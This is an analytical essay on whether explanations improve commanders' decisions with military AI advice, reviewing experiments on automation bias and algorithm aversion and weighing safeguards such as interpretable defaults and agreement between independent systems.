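At a Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing on military AI on 16 September, witnesses before the House of Representatives body concentrated on whether the person who approves a strike can still judge it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, as Oliverio reports. In Ukraine, AI has shortened some decisions from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that this speed makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

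This criticism also applies to readable models. An officer with thirty seconds per target can't test the assumptions in even a three-line table, and a target list from a simple database can be approved as quickly as one from a neural network. The duty to verify depends on what is feasible, so an armed force that leaves its staff no time to check might claim that checking wasn't feasible. That would be a poor defence if the force chose the pace itself, as the United States apparently did in Iran.

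Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged the commission to look beyond a system's autonomy and ask whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in the environment where the force will use it, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He said small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce very different outputs, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex one reached a recommendation. An audit requires a record of which data the system used, how old that data was and what the officer saw, but it doesn't require the commander to follow the model's reasoning before a strike. More than nine months after Minab, the public still has no such record.

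## What explanations do to commanders' decisions

The law lets commanders act on a good deal of advice that nobody can explain. Premise 4 is that, without a rule requiring explanations, commanders would act on the better recommendations and get better results. Whether they would depends on how people treat advice as well as on how good the advice is, because a recommendation that the commander ignores does neither good nor harm.

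### From the system's accuracy to the team's

Team performance is the quality of the decisions a person and a system make together, as distinct from the accuracy of the system alone. It falls when people rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias, or reject it more than they should, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give a deadly example of aversion, in which the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, went with their own wrong judgment.

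Suppose that a commander working alone makes the right decision 70 per cent of the time. An opaque system is right 90 per cent of the time, but it gives no reasons, so the commander follows it in only 60 per cent of cases and otherwise decides alone. Another system explains its recommendations. It is less accurate, but the commander follows it more often. The numbers are invented:

| | Opaque system | Explained system |
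| --- | --- | --- |
| System's accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| Cases in which the commander follows it | 60% | 85% |
| Right decisions from following it | 54% | 73.1% |
| Right decisions from overriding it | 28% | 10.5% |
| **Team performance** | **82%** | **83.6%** |

If *h* is the commander's accuracy, *s* the system's and *f* the share of cases in which the commander follows it, then

team performance = *h* + *f*(*s* − *h*)

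The commander does 1.6 points better with the explained system, although it is 4 points less accurate. The opaque system gives the better result once the commander follows it in more than 68 per cent of cases, because 70 + 0.68 × 20 = 83.6, which is the result with the explained system. The commander might follow it that often after a run of good results, even without any explanation.

Whether premise 4 is true in this example depends on what the commander would use instead of unexplained advice. If the army has the explained system ready, a rule against unexplained advice raises team performance from 82 to 83.6 per cent, and premise 4 is false. If no such system exists, the commander has to decide alone, so the rule lowers performance from 82 to 70 per cent, and premise 4 is true.

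The formula holds only if the commander's overrides are unrelated to whether the system is right. In 1,000 decisions the explained system makes 140 mistakes, and a commander who follows it 85 per cent of the time, without being able to tell good advice from bad, accepts 119 of them. But explanations might help the commander spot mistakes. If the commander still follows 850 recommendations but accepts only 70 of the mistakes, 780 of those decisions are right. If the commander is also still right in 70 per cent of the 150 overrides, that adds 105, for a total of 88.5 per cent. That is better than the explained system or the commander alone, but worse than the opaque system alone, which would be right 90 per cent of the time.

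Explanations might also make the AI's mistakes more convincing. If the commander accepts all 140 mistakes and 710 correct recommendations, team performance is 81.5 per cent, slightly worse than with the opaque system. The commander follows the advice 85 per cent of the time in all three versions, so a study that measures only how often people accept advice can't show whether explanations improve their decisions.

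Overrides of an opaque system needn't be random either. A commander may override it because a scout has just reported something that wasn't in the system's data. If the 400 overrides included all 100 of the system's mistakes, the team would be right 88 per cent of the time.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The study closest to premise 4 is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. This is the opposite of what many people fear, which is that soldiers will approve whatever such a system recommends. Explanations reduced the aversion and led participants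 to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

This counts against premise 4, since it suggests that soldiers who are free to use unexplained advice will often turn it down. But it shows only that explaining the advice changed how willing people were to use it, not that it improved their decisions. A simulated strike may have no correct answer to compare those decisions with.

"Aversion" is also hard to establish when civilians are at risk. Suppose that wrongly striking a target is *n* times as bad as rightly striking it is good. Approving the strike is worthwhile only if the recommendation has a better than *n*/(*n* + 1) chance of being right. That threshold is 90 per cent when *n* is 9 and 95 per cent when *n* is 19. So an officer who rejects a 90 per cent reliable recommendation to hit a building full of families may be weighing the risk correctly.

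According to a reader's comment on *AI for Military Support*, a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), both of the paper's experiments compared AI recommendations with those of human analysts, and the second also showed three pieces of source data for each strike. The preference for human analysts was weaker in the second. Preferring the human does look like bias if the human and the machine are equally reliable, whatever the stakes. But if only the second experiment included explanations, some other difference between the two experiments could have contributed to the weaker preference.

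An opaque system can also supply source data, which are not the faithful explanation that premise 3 requires. If it was the source data that reduced the aversion, an army could get the same benefit without restricting its choice of models.

The same reader reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, although none of these factors affects whether a recommendation is sound.

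### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues measured something closer to accuracy. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians came from nine countries, had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Each person judged whether an aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested.

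The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the answer for themselves:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The percentages are shares of all these rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

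They conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But the rejection figures are probably too high, because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer was counted as having rejected correct advice. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and about four rounds in nine came with AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with advice. The percentages are based on 516, which is nearly all of them.

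The AI's advice was also right only about half the time, because the researchers had randomised it. That is no better than chance when choosing between friend and enemy, so cadets lost nothing on average by ignoring it, though they didn't know this. The study is therefore a poor guide to how much people lose by ignoring a good system.

The finding about wrong advice is more solid, though training in the use of AI is only one possible reason for it. Cadets also had less need of advice because they were better at reading tail fins. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while civilians got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but cadets might also have been more motivated or, because they were tested three years later, more used to AI mistakes.

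Cadets also paid attention to the description of the adviser, changing their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was said to be well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. Among civilians the difference was negligible. An army would want its officers to take a system's record into account in this way, but in the experiment the label was meaningless, because advisers described as well tested were wrong just as often as the others. The experiment didn't test explanations, but it suggests that a statement about testing can change what future officers do, so such statements need to be accurate.

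### Staff officers in two exercises

Wargames resemble work in a headquarters more closely than an aircraft quiz does, but they allow much less experimental control. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Participants used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network.

In one exercise, a team playing a US Army headquarters for the Pacific asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the problem half an hour into the game, yet one still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change course.

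They attribute this to automation bias and anchoring, which is the tendency to stay close to the first proposal one hears. Any staff officer can understand that a plan needs more resources than are available, so opacity was not the problem. A faithful explanation that listed what the plan took into account might have revealed the omission sooner, but the player who deferred to the machine already knew about the flaw.

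In the other exercise, army strategists drafted a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they evidently didn't just copy it. Neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf infer from Donovan's omission that such models can't reason about situations without precedent. One omission by a model that was already more than a year old is weak evidence for that, especially since the strategists left out Taiwan too.

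Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They did not compare explained with unexplained advice, and they report no measure of how good the plans were. The exercises do show that officers can rely on a machine too much, although Israeli personnel in an experiment relied on one too little.

Other military research is also mixed. The Australian Army Research Centre put people in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and observed their choices instead of asking about them. It concluded that people may ignore an AI tool's output. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about imaginary AI systems with varying features. The officers trusted a system more if its purpose was non-lethal, if it was precise, if people kept some control over it and if there was international oversight. Their survey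 answers may not match how they would act on a recommendation.

Reports from the war in Gaza seem to contradict the Israeli experiment. Fortune (2024) relayed accounts by unnamed sources that staff checked Lavender's proposed targets mostly by confirming that the target was a man. Fortune could not verify these accounts, and the Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike.

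The experiment and the reports could both be right. A volunteer in an experiment can reject a recommendation without consequences, whereas an officer in a war may have orders to approve targets above a certain score. Kahn and colleagues point out that an operator who follows a procedure that relies too heavily on the machine isn't showing automation bias. The mistake is in the procedure, and a better explanation on the operator's screen may do little to correct it.

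### Whether explanations only make people defer

James Ryseff, a policy analyst at the research institution RAND, argues in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (2024) that explanations don't work. He writes that experiments have repeatedly shown that people defer to an AI more when it explains itself, but the human-AI team becomes no more accurate.

His first reason is that people normally assume others are telling the truth unless they notice signs of deception, and an AI shows none of the usual signs. His second is that an explanation describes how the AI got its answer, not how to get the right one. Someone who doesn't know how to find the right answer will mainly be impressed that the AI seems thorough, while someone who does can judge the answer without an explanation.

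The second reason leaves out people who couldn't have found the answer but can check it once they know what to look for. In the invented river example, an officer who would never have thought of the railway yard can still look for the bridging equipment in a photograph. Ryseff's argument is much stronger when there is nothing to look for, as when a model's explanation lists only the inputs that raised a man's threat score.

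Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran one of the best tests of the claim in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They noticed that earlier studies had credited explanations with improving people's decisions in cases where the AI alone was more accurate than people using its help. In one of these studies, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time on their own and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time, so anything that made people defer to it would have raised their accuracy.

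Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They had 1,626 people judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also got an explanation, such as a written argument for the answer or highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI.

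People with AI advice did better on every task than people alone or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve on the confidence figure. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The formula for team performance shows why they would. If explanations make people accept more advice, right or wrong, *f* rises, and each extra percentage point of acceptance adds (*s* − *h*)/100 points to the team's accuracy. When the AI is much better than the person, as in the earlier studies, extra acceptance helps even if people can't tell good advice from bad. It changes nothing when the two are equally accurate, because *s* − *h* is zero, and it lowers accuracy when the AI is worse.

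This also makes the Israeli result look less like a contradiction of Ryseff's claim. *Black Box Warfare* describes greater acceptance as reduced aversion, while Ryseff would describe it as greater deference. Whether greater acceptance is good depends on how accurate the system is compared with the soldiers, and someone would have to measure that in a real war.

Bansal and colleagues also tried to make explanations less one-sided. In a pilot with 50 beer reviews, participants accepted wrong advice less often when the AI highlighted the evidence for both answers than when it highlighted only the evidence for its own. But they were more accurate overall with the one-sided version. The researchers then had the AI show both sides only when its confidence was low, which didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

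### What the combined experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of such experiments. It covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

To combine results from such different tasks, the review expresses each one as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23) but better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). The invented commander fits the same pattern, scoring 82 per cent with the opaque system, which is below the system's 90 per cent alone but above the commander's 70 per cent without it.

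The comparison with people alone is more relevant to premise 4, which is about commanders who decide whether to use a piece of advice and can't hand the decision to the machine. On that comparison, the review supports the premise, because advice usually helped even when people used it badly. Neither explaining the advice nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

Performance did depend on who was better at the task. The combination of person and AI beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46 relative to the better of the two), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the experimental set-ups, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

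They illustrate this with one research team's results on two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The hotel result is what the formula would give if people followed the AI in 78 per cent of cases without being able to tell when it was right. No rate of acceptance would give the bird result, because a random mixture of 81 and 73 can't come to 90. The people in the bird task must have accepted the AI's advice mainly where it was right and they were wrong.

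This is a problem for the most ambitious uses of military AI. Premise 1 concerns decisions where the machine's recommendations are better than anything people can come up with, and people tend to be worst at telling its good advice from its bad on those same decisions.

Results varied widely between experiments, and many participants were online workers or students with little at stake. Explanations had no effect on average, but this could be because large effects in opposite directions cancelled out.

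Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) found signs of exactly that in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. In the latest version, from August 2026, they went back to the 74 papers in the review and checked whether participants found out if their answers had been right. Only ten papers included any condition with such feedback. The typical study was one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on results.

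When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the combination did better (*g* = 0.3), although plausible values ranged from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may have been no benefit. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly when people can learn from results which explanations to believe.

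None of the experiments randomly assigned who got feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the results. The positive result also comes from only 24 comparisons. But if Berger and colleagues are right, their finding about feedback matters for commanders, who may wait months to learn how a plan turned out. Berger and colleagues caution that late or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

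### Lessons from DARPA and a thin body of evidence

DARPA's Explainable AI programme also tested explanations on about 12,700 people. A researcher guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, and the other 10,800 worked alone, for instance on Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. Turek reports that people preferred systems that explained their decisions, but this is weak evidence that explanations improved their performance. The programme also found that an explanation improves people's work only if the task is hard enough for them to need it, and that the effort of understanding it can make their work worse.

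Turek's lesson that explanations help most when the AI is wrong seems to conflict with Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations made people less accurate in those cases. One possible reason is that only some explanations reveal the AI's mistake. If an image classifier reports a tank but highlights the sky, the mistake is obvious. If a text classifier labels a sarcastic review as positive and highlights its positive words, the explanation makes the wrong answer look more convincing.

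A DARPA-funded study of a medical system shows another way an explanation can succeed without improving decisions. After radiologists saw examples of what the system had learned about collapsed lungs, they could predict its output better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. This helps someone who has to judge the system, but doesn't by itself help the patient.

Explanations that people can question may work better than ones they can only read. *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium*, a retrospective by one of the DARPA teams, reports that simply displaying explanations next to answers had limited benefits, for example when teaching people to identify birds. Many other teams in the programme got better results when people could interact with the explanations. Berkeley researchers went further and let people give advice to a self-driving car. The outcome measured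 was again trust, which increased more than it did with explanations alone.

Researchers who develop explanation methods seldom test them on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in their titles or abstracts, and 128 of those, 0.7 per cent of the total, had tested an explanation on people.

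The true share is probably higher. The search terms did not include the common phrase "user study", so the search would apparently have missed the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, whose abstract uses it. Suh and colleagues reply to such objections that even if the true share were ten times their estimate, it would be only 7 per cent.

The quality of the 128 tests is also a problem. Thirteen of the papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many used students instead of the pilots or doctors the method was meant for. Some only asked people whether they found the system explainable. An army that buys software advertised as explainable therefore has little assurance that the explanations have helped anyone, let alone officers, make better decisions.

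### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement disappears once one compares what each study varied and what it measured:

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Black Box Warfare* | AI or human analyst, explanatory features | Willingness to use recommendations |
| Kahn and colleagues | AI or human adviser, claims about testing, correctness of advice | Changes of answer after right and wrong advice |
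| Wilcox and Metcalf | Nothing systematically | Observed behaviour in exercises |
| Lushenko | Purpose, results and oversight of imaginary systems | Stated trust |
| Bansal and colleagues | Presence and form of explanations | Accuracy of final answers |

Only Bansal and colleagues both varied explanations and measured accuracy, and their participants were not soldiers. Together, the military studies show that soldiers can trust AI too little or too much and that information about a system changes how they respond to it, but they don't show that explanations improve military decisions.

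Much of the remaining conflict is probably due to differences in users' expertise. People who know the subject can check an explanation against what they know, while others can judge only whether it sounds good. National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals did cognitive tasks more accurately when an AI gave more explainable recommendations, but that people who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. The recommendations were about user-interface settings, which is very different from choosing a target, but it is plausible that the senior officers best able to use an explanation would also be the least inclined to read it.

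The form of the explanation also matters. An officer can verify three pieces of source data about a target. Highlighted words or a list of influential inputs mostly show what influenced the model's output, and fluent reasons from a language model may only make its answer more persuasive. Source data is more likely to help people reject bad advice, although no experiment has yet compared all these forms on the same military task.

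Time pressure is the condition with the least evidence. The cadets had seconds to look at each aircraft but no explanations to read, and the people who judged beer reviews were under far less pressure than officers in combat. Turek's finding about mental effort suggests that explanations become less useful as time gets shorter. An officer with no time to check an explanation may still take its presence as a sign that the system worked properly.

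These conditions are least favourable for the recommendations that concern Hill and Blair most. When no officer would have thought of a plan, the commander's experience is a poor guide, there may be nothing to check before the deadline, and nobody has seen how similar plans turned out. An explanation would then mainly make the commander more willing to go ahead. That improves results only if the system's surprising recommendations are better than the commander's own plans, which the explanation can't establish.

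## Designs for decision support when understanding is incomplete

Because an explanation can't establish that a surprising recommendation is good, an armed force that uses opaque systems needs other safeguards before a recommendation becomes an order. It can restrict which models it buys, fit explanations to the people who read them, compare several systems, test the plans themselves, or train and examine the people who use the systems. These designs address different premises of the constraint argument, and all have drawbacks.

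### Interpretable models unless an opaque one proves better

An army can use interpretable models by default and adopt an opaque model only if it performs better by a margin the army set beforehand. The developer builds the best version of each and tests both on cases that neither has seen. This lets the army test premise 1 one task at a time instead of treating it as a general claim about AI. Interpretable models perform only slightly worse on most tabular data but probably much worse on images, so the army would end up using both kinds.

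The test can require more than a few hundred cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models forecast whether convoys will arrive on time, and that the opaque model is right 3 percentage points more often on 400 past convoys. The models disagree on 48 convoys, and the opaque model is right on 30 of them and the interpretable model on 18. If the models were equally good, one or the other would have a lead at least that large by chance about one time in nine. With 1,600 convoys and the same proportions, the split would be 120 to 72, and a lead that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

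The test cases also have to differ from the training cases. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, describe a neural network they trained to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. It played about as well as a person and seemed to use clever tactics, such as turning into a side street at the last moment. But when the researchers removed enemies or moved the player to another part of the board, its score fell sharply. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations, which a test on ordinary games would not have revealed.

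The margin should also be measured by how well officers and the model perform together, because officers may use the more accurate model less well. Druce and colleagues suggest that people may get better results with a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI than with a more capable one. They did not test this, but an army could by giving each model to a different group of officers.

This design works badly for choosing courses of action. No one learns how a rejected plan would have turned out, so no one can prove that an opaque planning system does better than the interpretable default, and the default stays in place even if the opaque system's plans are better. An army could accept gains measured in wargames instead, but only to the extent that it trusts the wargames.

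### Explanations fitted to the user

An army that has already chosen an opaque model can try to make premise 2 false by giving each user an explanation they can follow. The US Air Force is paying for one attempt, Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Explainability (RELAX). According to Charles River Analytics' *New AI framework aims to bring explainability to autonomous decision-making*, the company has a $1.8 million contract to explain deep reinforcement learning agents. These are neural networks that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

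The developers are compiling an "explanation dictionary" of concepts that operators already understand. They then fit a causal model, which describes how changing one thing affects another, to link those concepts to the agent's choices. The operator's screen will show which features mattered most and what the agent predicts will happen next.

Jeff Druce, the lead researcher, told the podcast From the Crows' Nest that a general and an AI specialist need very different explanations, and that one user may want a graph while another wants a story. He found counterfactuals especially helpful. These describe what would have changed the agent's choice. For example, one AI would have taken a different defensive posture if an enemy's health had been below a certain level.

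JED's *Speed Alone Won't Bridge the AI Trust Gap* (2025) credits RELAX with statistically significant findings that users understood the agent better, used it more effectively and trusted it more. But Druce said in the interview that the study came from a former project. His description matches CAMEL, which Charles River Analytics carried out for DARPA's Explainable AI programme. The company's announcement of RELAX mentions several studies with people but gives none of their results.

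In the CAMEL study, people with 50 to 100 hours' experience of StarCraft II defended a base in a small custom version of the game. They could command all their marines themselves or hand some to an AI. The researchers had rigged the AI to fail in about a third of the attacks. For example, if an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the number of marines was odd, the AI's marines stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy.

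In Charles River Analytics' *CAMEL*, participants understood the AI better and scored higher after studying explanations of its actions. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. Many participants learned to work around the AI's faults by luring enemies out of the bottom left. Participants also got better at choosing when to use the AI, following it where it performed well and not where it performed badly. This selective use is much better evidence that the explanations helped than a rise in trust would be.

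The study's conditions were still very different from those in a headquarters. The researchers had planted the faults, so they knew which explanations were correct, but nobody has a list of the faults in a real planning system. Participants also studied the explanations between games, because the AI was too complex to explain in real time. An earlier, more complicated scenario had failed because the AI it needed was too complex to explain in about an hour to people with no background in AI. The researchers then balanced the difficulty of the task against what they could explain, so the study does not refute premise 2 for the most capable systems.

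Some participants also understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no person would fail in that way. Officers may well do the same.

Two smaller studies by the same team had worse results. In *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface*, Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues (2019) asked 22 people to work with a system that detects pedestrians. Explanations increased their trust and acceptance but did not help them predict what the system would do. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) had 18 people watch AI agents play Amidar. On a five-point scale, acceptance averaged 4.02 with explanations and 2.67 without. Trust averaged 3.32 with explanations and 2.6 without. The abstract describes the difference in trust as statistically significant, but it was not. Explanations did not clearly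 improve people's predictions of what the agents would do.

The StarCraft players may have done better because they had a guided tutorial, read explanations aloud and compared clear examples of good and bad behaviour.

If the agent relies on something that matches no concept in RELAX's dictionary, the explanation has to leave it out or replace it with the nearest familiar idea. This is most likely to happen with the recommendations that interest Hill and Blair most.

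### Agreement between independent systems

Hill and Blair propose comparing outputs as an alternative to explanations. Several systems, built with different algorithms or training data, would work on the same problem. If their answers matched, the commander would receive the recommendation. If the answers conflicted, people would look for the cause, such as bad data or a hidden bias. This replaces the rule in premise 3 with a requirement that the systems agree. It would also make premise 4 more plausible, because the advice that reached the commander would be better on average.

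The idea comes from field artillery. A gun crew fires only when independently calculated firing solutions match within a tolerance, and observers then correct the aim by watching where the first rounds land. The analogy to correcting aim is weaker than the analogy to matching calculations, because an observer can see how far a shell fell from the target, but a disagreement between two systems shows only that at least one of them is wrong.

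An invented example shows how much the check depends on independence. Three systems answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bridge can carry tanks, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2 per cent of cases and all are wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent, so a unanimous answer is right 51.2/52 = 98.5 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that in 10 per cent of cases all three fail together, perhaps because they use the same outdated map. For each system to be right 80 per cent of the time overall, it must be right in 8/9 of the remaining cases. All three are right in 0.9 × (8/9)³ = 63.2 per cent of cases, and all three are wrong in 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 10.1 per cent.

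| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Shared failures in 10% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three right | 512 | 632 |
| All three wrong | 8 | 101 |
| Systems disagree, so people look | 480 | 267 |
| **Unanimous answers that are right** | **98.5%** | **86.2%** |

With shared failures, the commander receives more than twelve times as many unanimous mistakes, even though each system's own accuracy is the same in both columns. This arrangement still looks better in daily use because the systems agree more often and the staff have fewer conflicts to resolve. The army would notice the problem only by testing all three systems on questions with known answers and counting how often they fail together.

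### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Current language models are far from independent of one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. On one set of questions, three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

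The study converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If three judges have a correlation of 0.56, a commander who hears the same answer from all of them has about as much evidence as 1.4 independent opinions would provide, not three.

Buying models from different companies does not make their errors independent. The errors of leading models from different companies were about as strongly correlated (0.42) as those of models from the same company (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small, openly downloadable ones was only 0.07. Adding five of these weaker models to six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the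 three leading models by themselves. An army may therefore have to accept lower accuracy to get more independent judgments. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. If their mistakes were independent, such agreement should be rare on questions with more than two possible answers. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent. No check based on agreement can detect an error when all the models give the same wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the chance of this the "shared-error floor".

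Asking one model the same question many times is cheaper than buying several models, but it is an even weaker check. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) had models answer each graduate-level science question 50 times. When GPT-4.1, now an old model, gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time, that answer was wrong in 48 per cent of cases.

Systems can also fail together because people gave them the same faulty instructions. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs and a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected from independent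 errors. Many of these joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Shared data can have the same effect. Before the strike on the school in Minab, the American targeting database reportedly still listed the site as a military facility. Three excellent systems that relied on that entry would all have classified the school as a military facility.

Comparing programs still helped in the interceptor experiment. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. In the invented example, too, the chance of being right rose from 80 to 86 per cent. None of these experiments involved military plans, though, so an army would have to measure joint failures on its own problems before it could calculate how much agreement raises the chance of being right.

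### Why agreement may screen out original plans

The more original a plan is, the less likely other systems are to come up with it too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the railway yard is the best target and that each of three independent systems has a 10 per cent chance of proposing it. On 1,000 such nights, at least one system would propose the yard on 271 nights, but all three would do so on only one. Requiring all three to agree is meant to save commanders from rejecting brilliant advice, but it would pass the best plan to the commander once and hold it back 270 times.

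Hill and Blair could reply that disagreement calls for human scrutiny, so the check would not discard the plan. But the people who scrutinise it would need reasons or evidence to choose between the yard and the bridge. If premise 2 is true, they can't get the reasons in time, and they would probably choose the more familiar target.

A better version would have the other systems assess the yard instead of waiting for them to propose it, since it is often easier to recognise a good plan than to find one. This is also closer to the artillery procedure, where the second calculation is for the same target. However, systems with similar training may share a bias against unusual plans, as they share other errors.

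A decision-support system could also learn when a minority answer is right. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) describes a program that combines the answers of three small models and can favour a minority answer in specialised subjects. It learned to do this from a few thousand examples with known answers, which no army has for campaign plans.

It is unclear how similar different models' plans would be. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of an "algorithmic monoculture" in which armies that use similar models lose the variety of thought they need to recognise deception and surprise. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute prominent evidence that models converge on the same ideas in open-ended writing. Some of the apparent similarity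 arises because the models are answering the same request. They don't settle whether the convergence is real, but they found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Staff could vary their prompts to get a wider range of plans before comparing any.

### Checking the plan instead of the reasoning

A commander can also test whether a plan would work without considering how the system reached it. This answers premise 3 by accepting evidence that the plan is sound in place of a faithful explanation. The same approach works whether the plan comes from an opaque network, a readable table or a colonel.

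Staff review comes first because it takes little effort. Officers check whether the trucks have enough fuel, whether the road can take the tanks and whether the units can arrive on time. The answers don't depend on the enemy's intentions.

A simulation can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether they are true. In the invented example, striking the railway yard delays the brigade by 27 hours on average. Suppose this average combines a 60 per cent chance that the bridging equipment comes by rail, which would mean a 45-hour delay, and a 40 per cent chance that it comes by road, which would mean no delay. Running the simulation 10,000 times instead of 100 would make the 45-hour estimate more precise, but it wouldn't test the 60 per cent, which somebody typed in. Striking the yard is better than striking the bridge, which causes a 21-hour delay, only if the chance of rail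 is above about 47 per cent. Sending a drone to look at the railway is therefore a better use of the staff's night than running the simulation more times.

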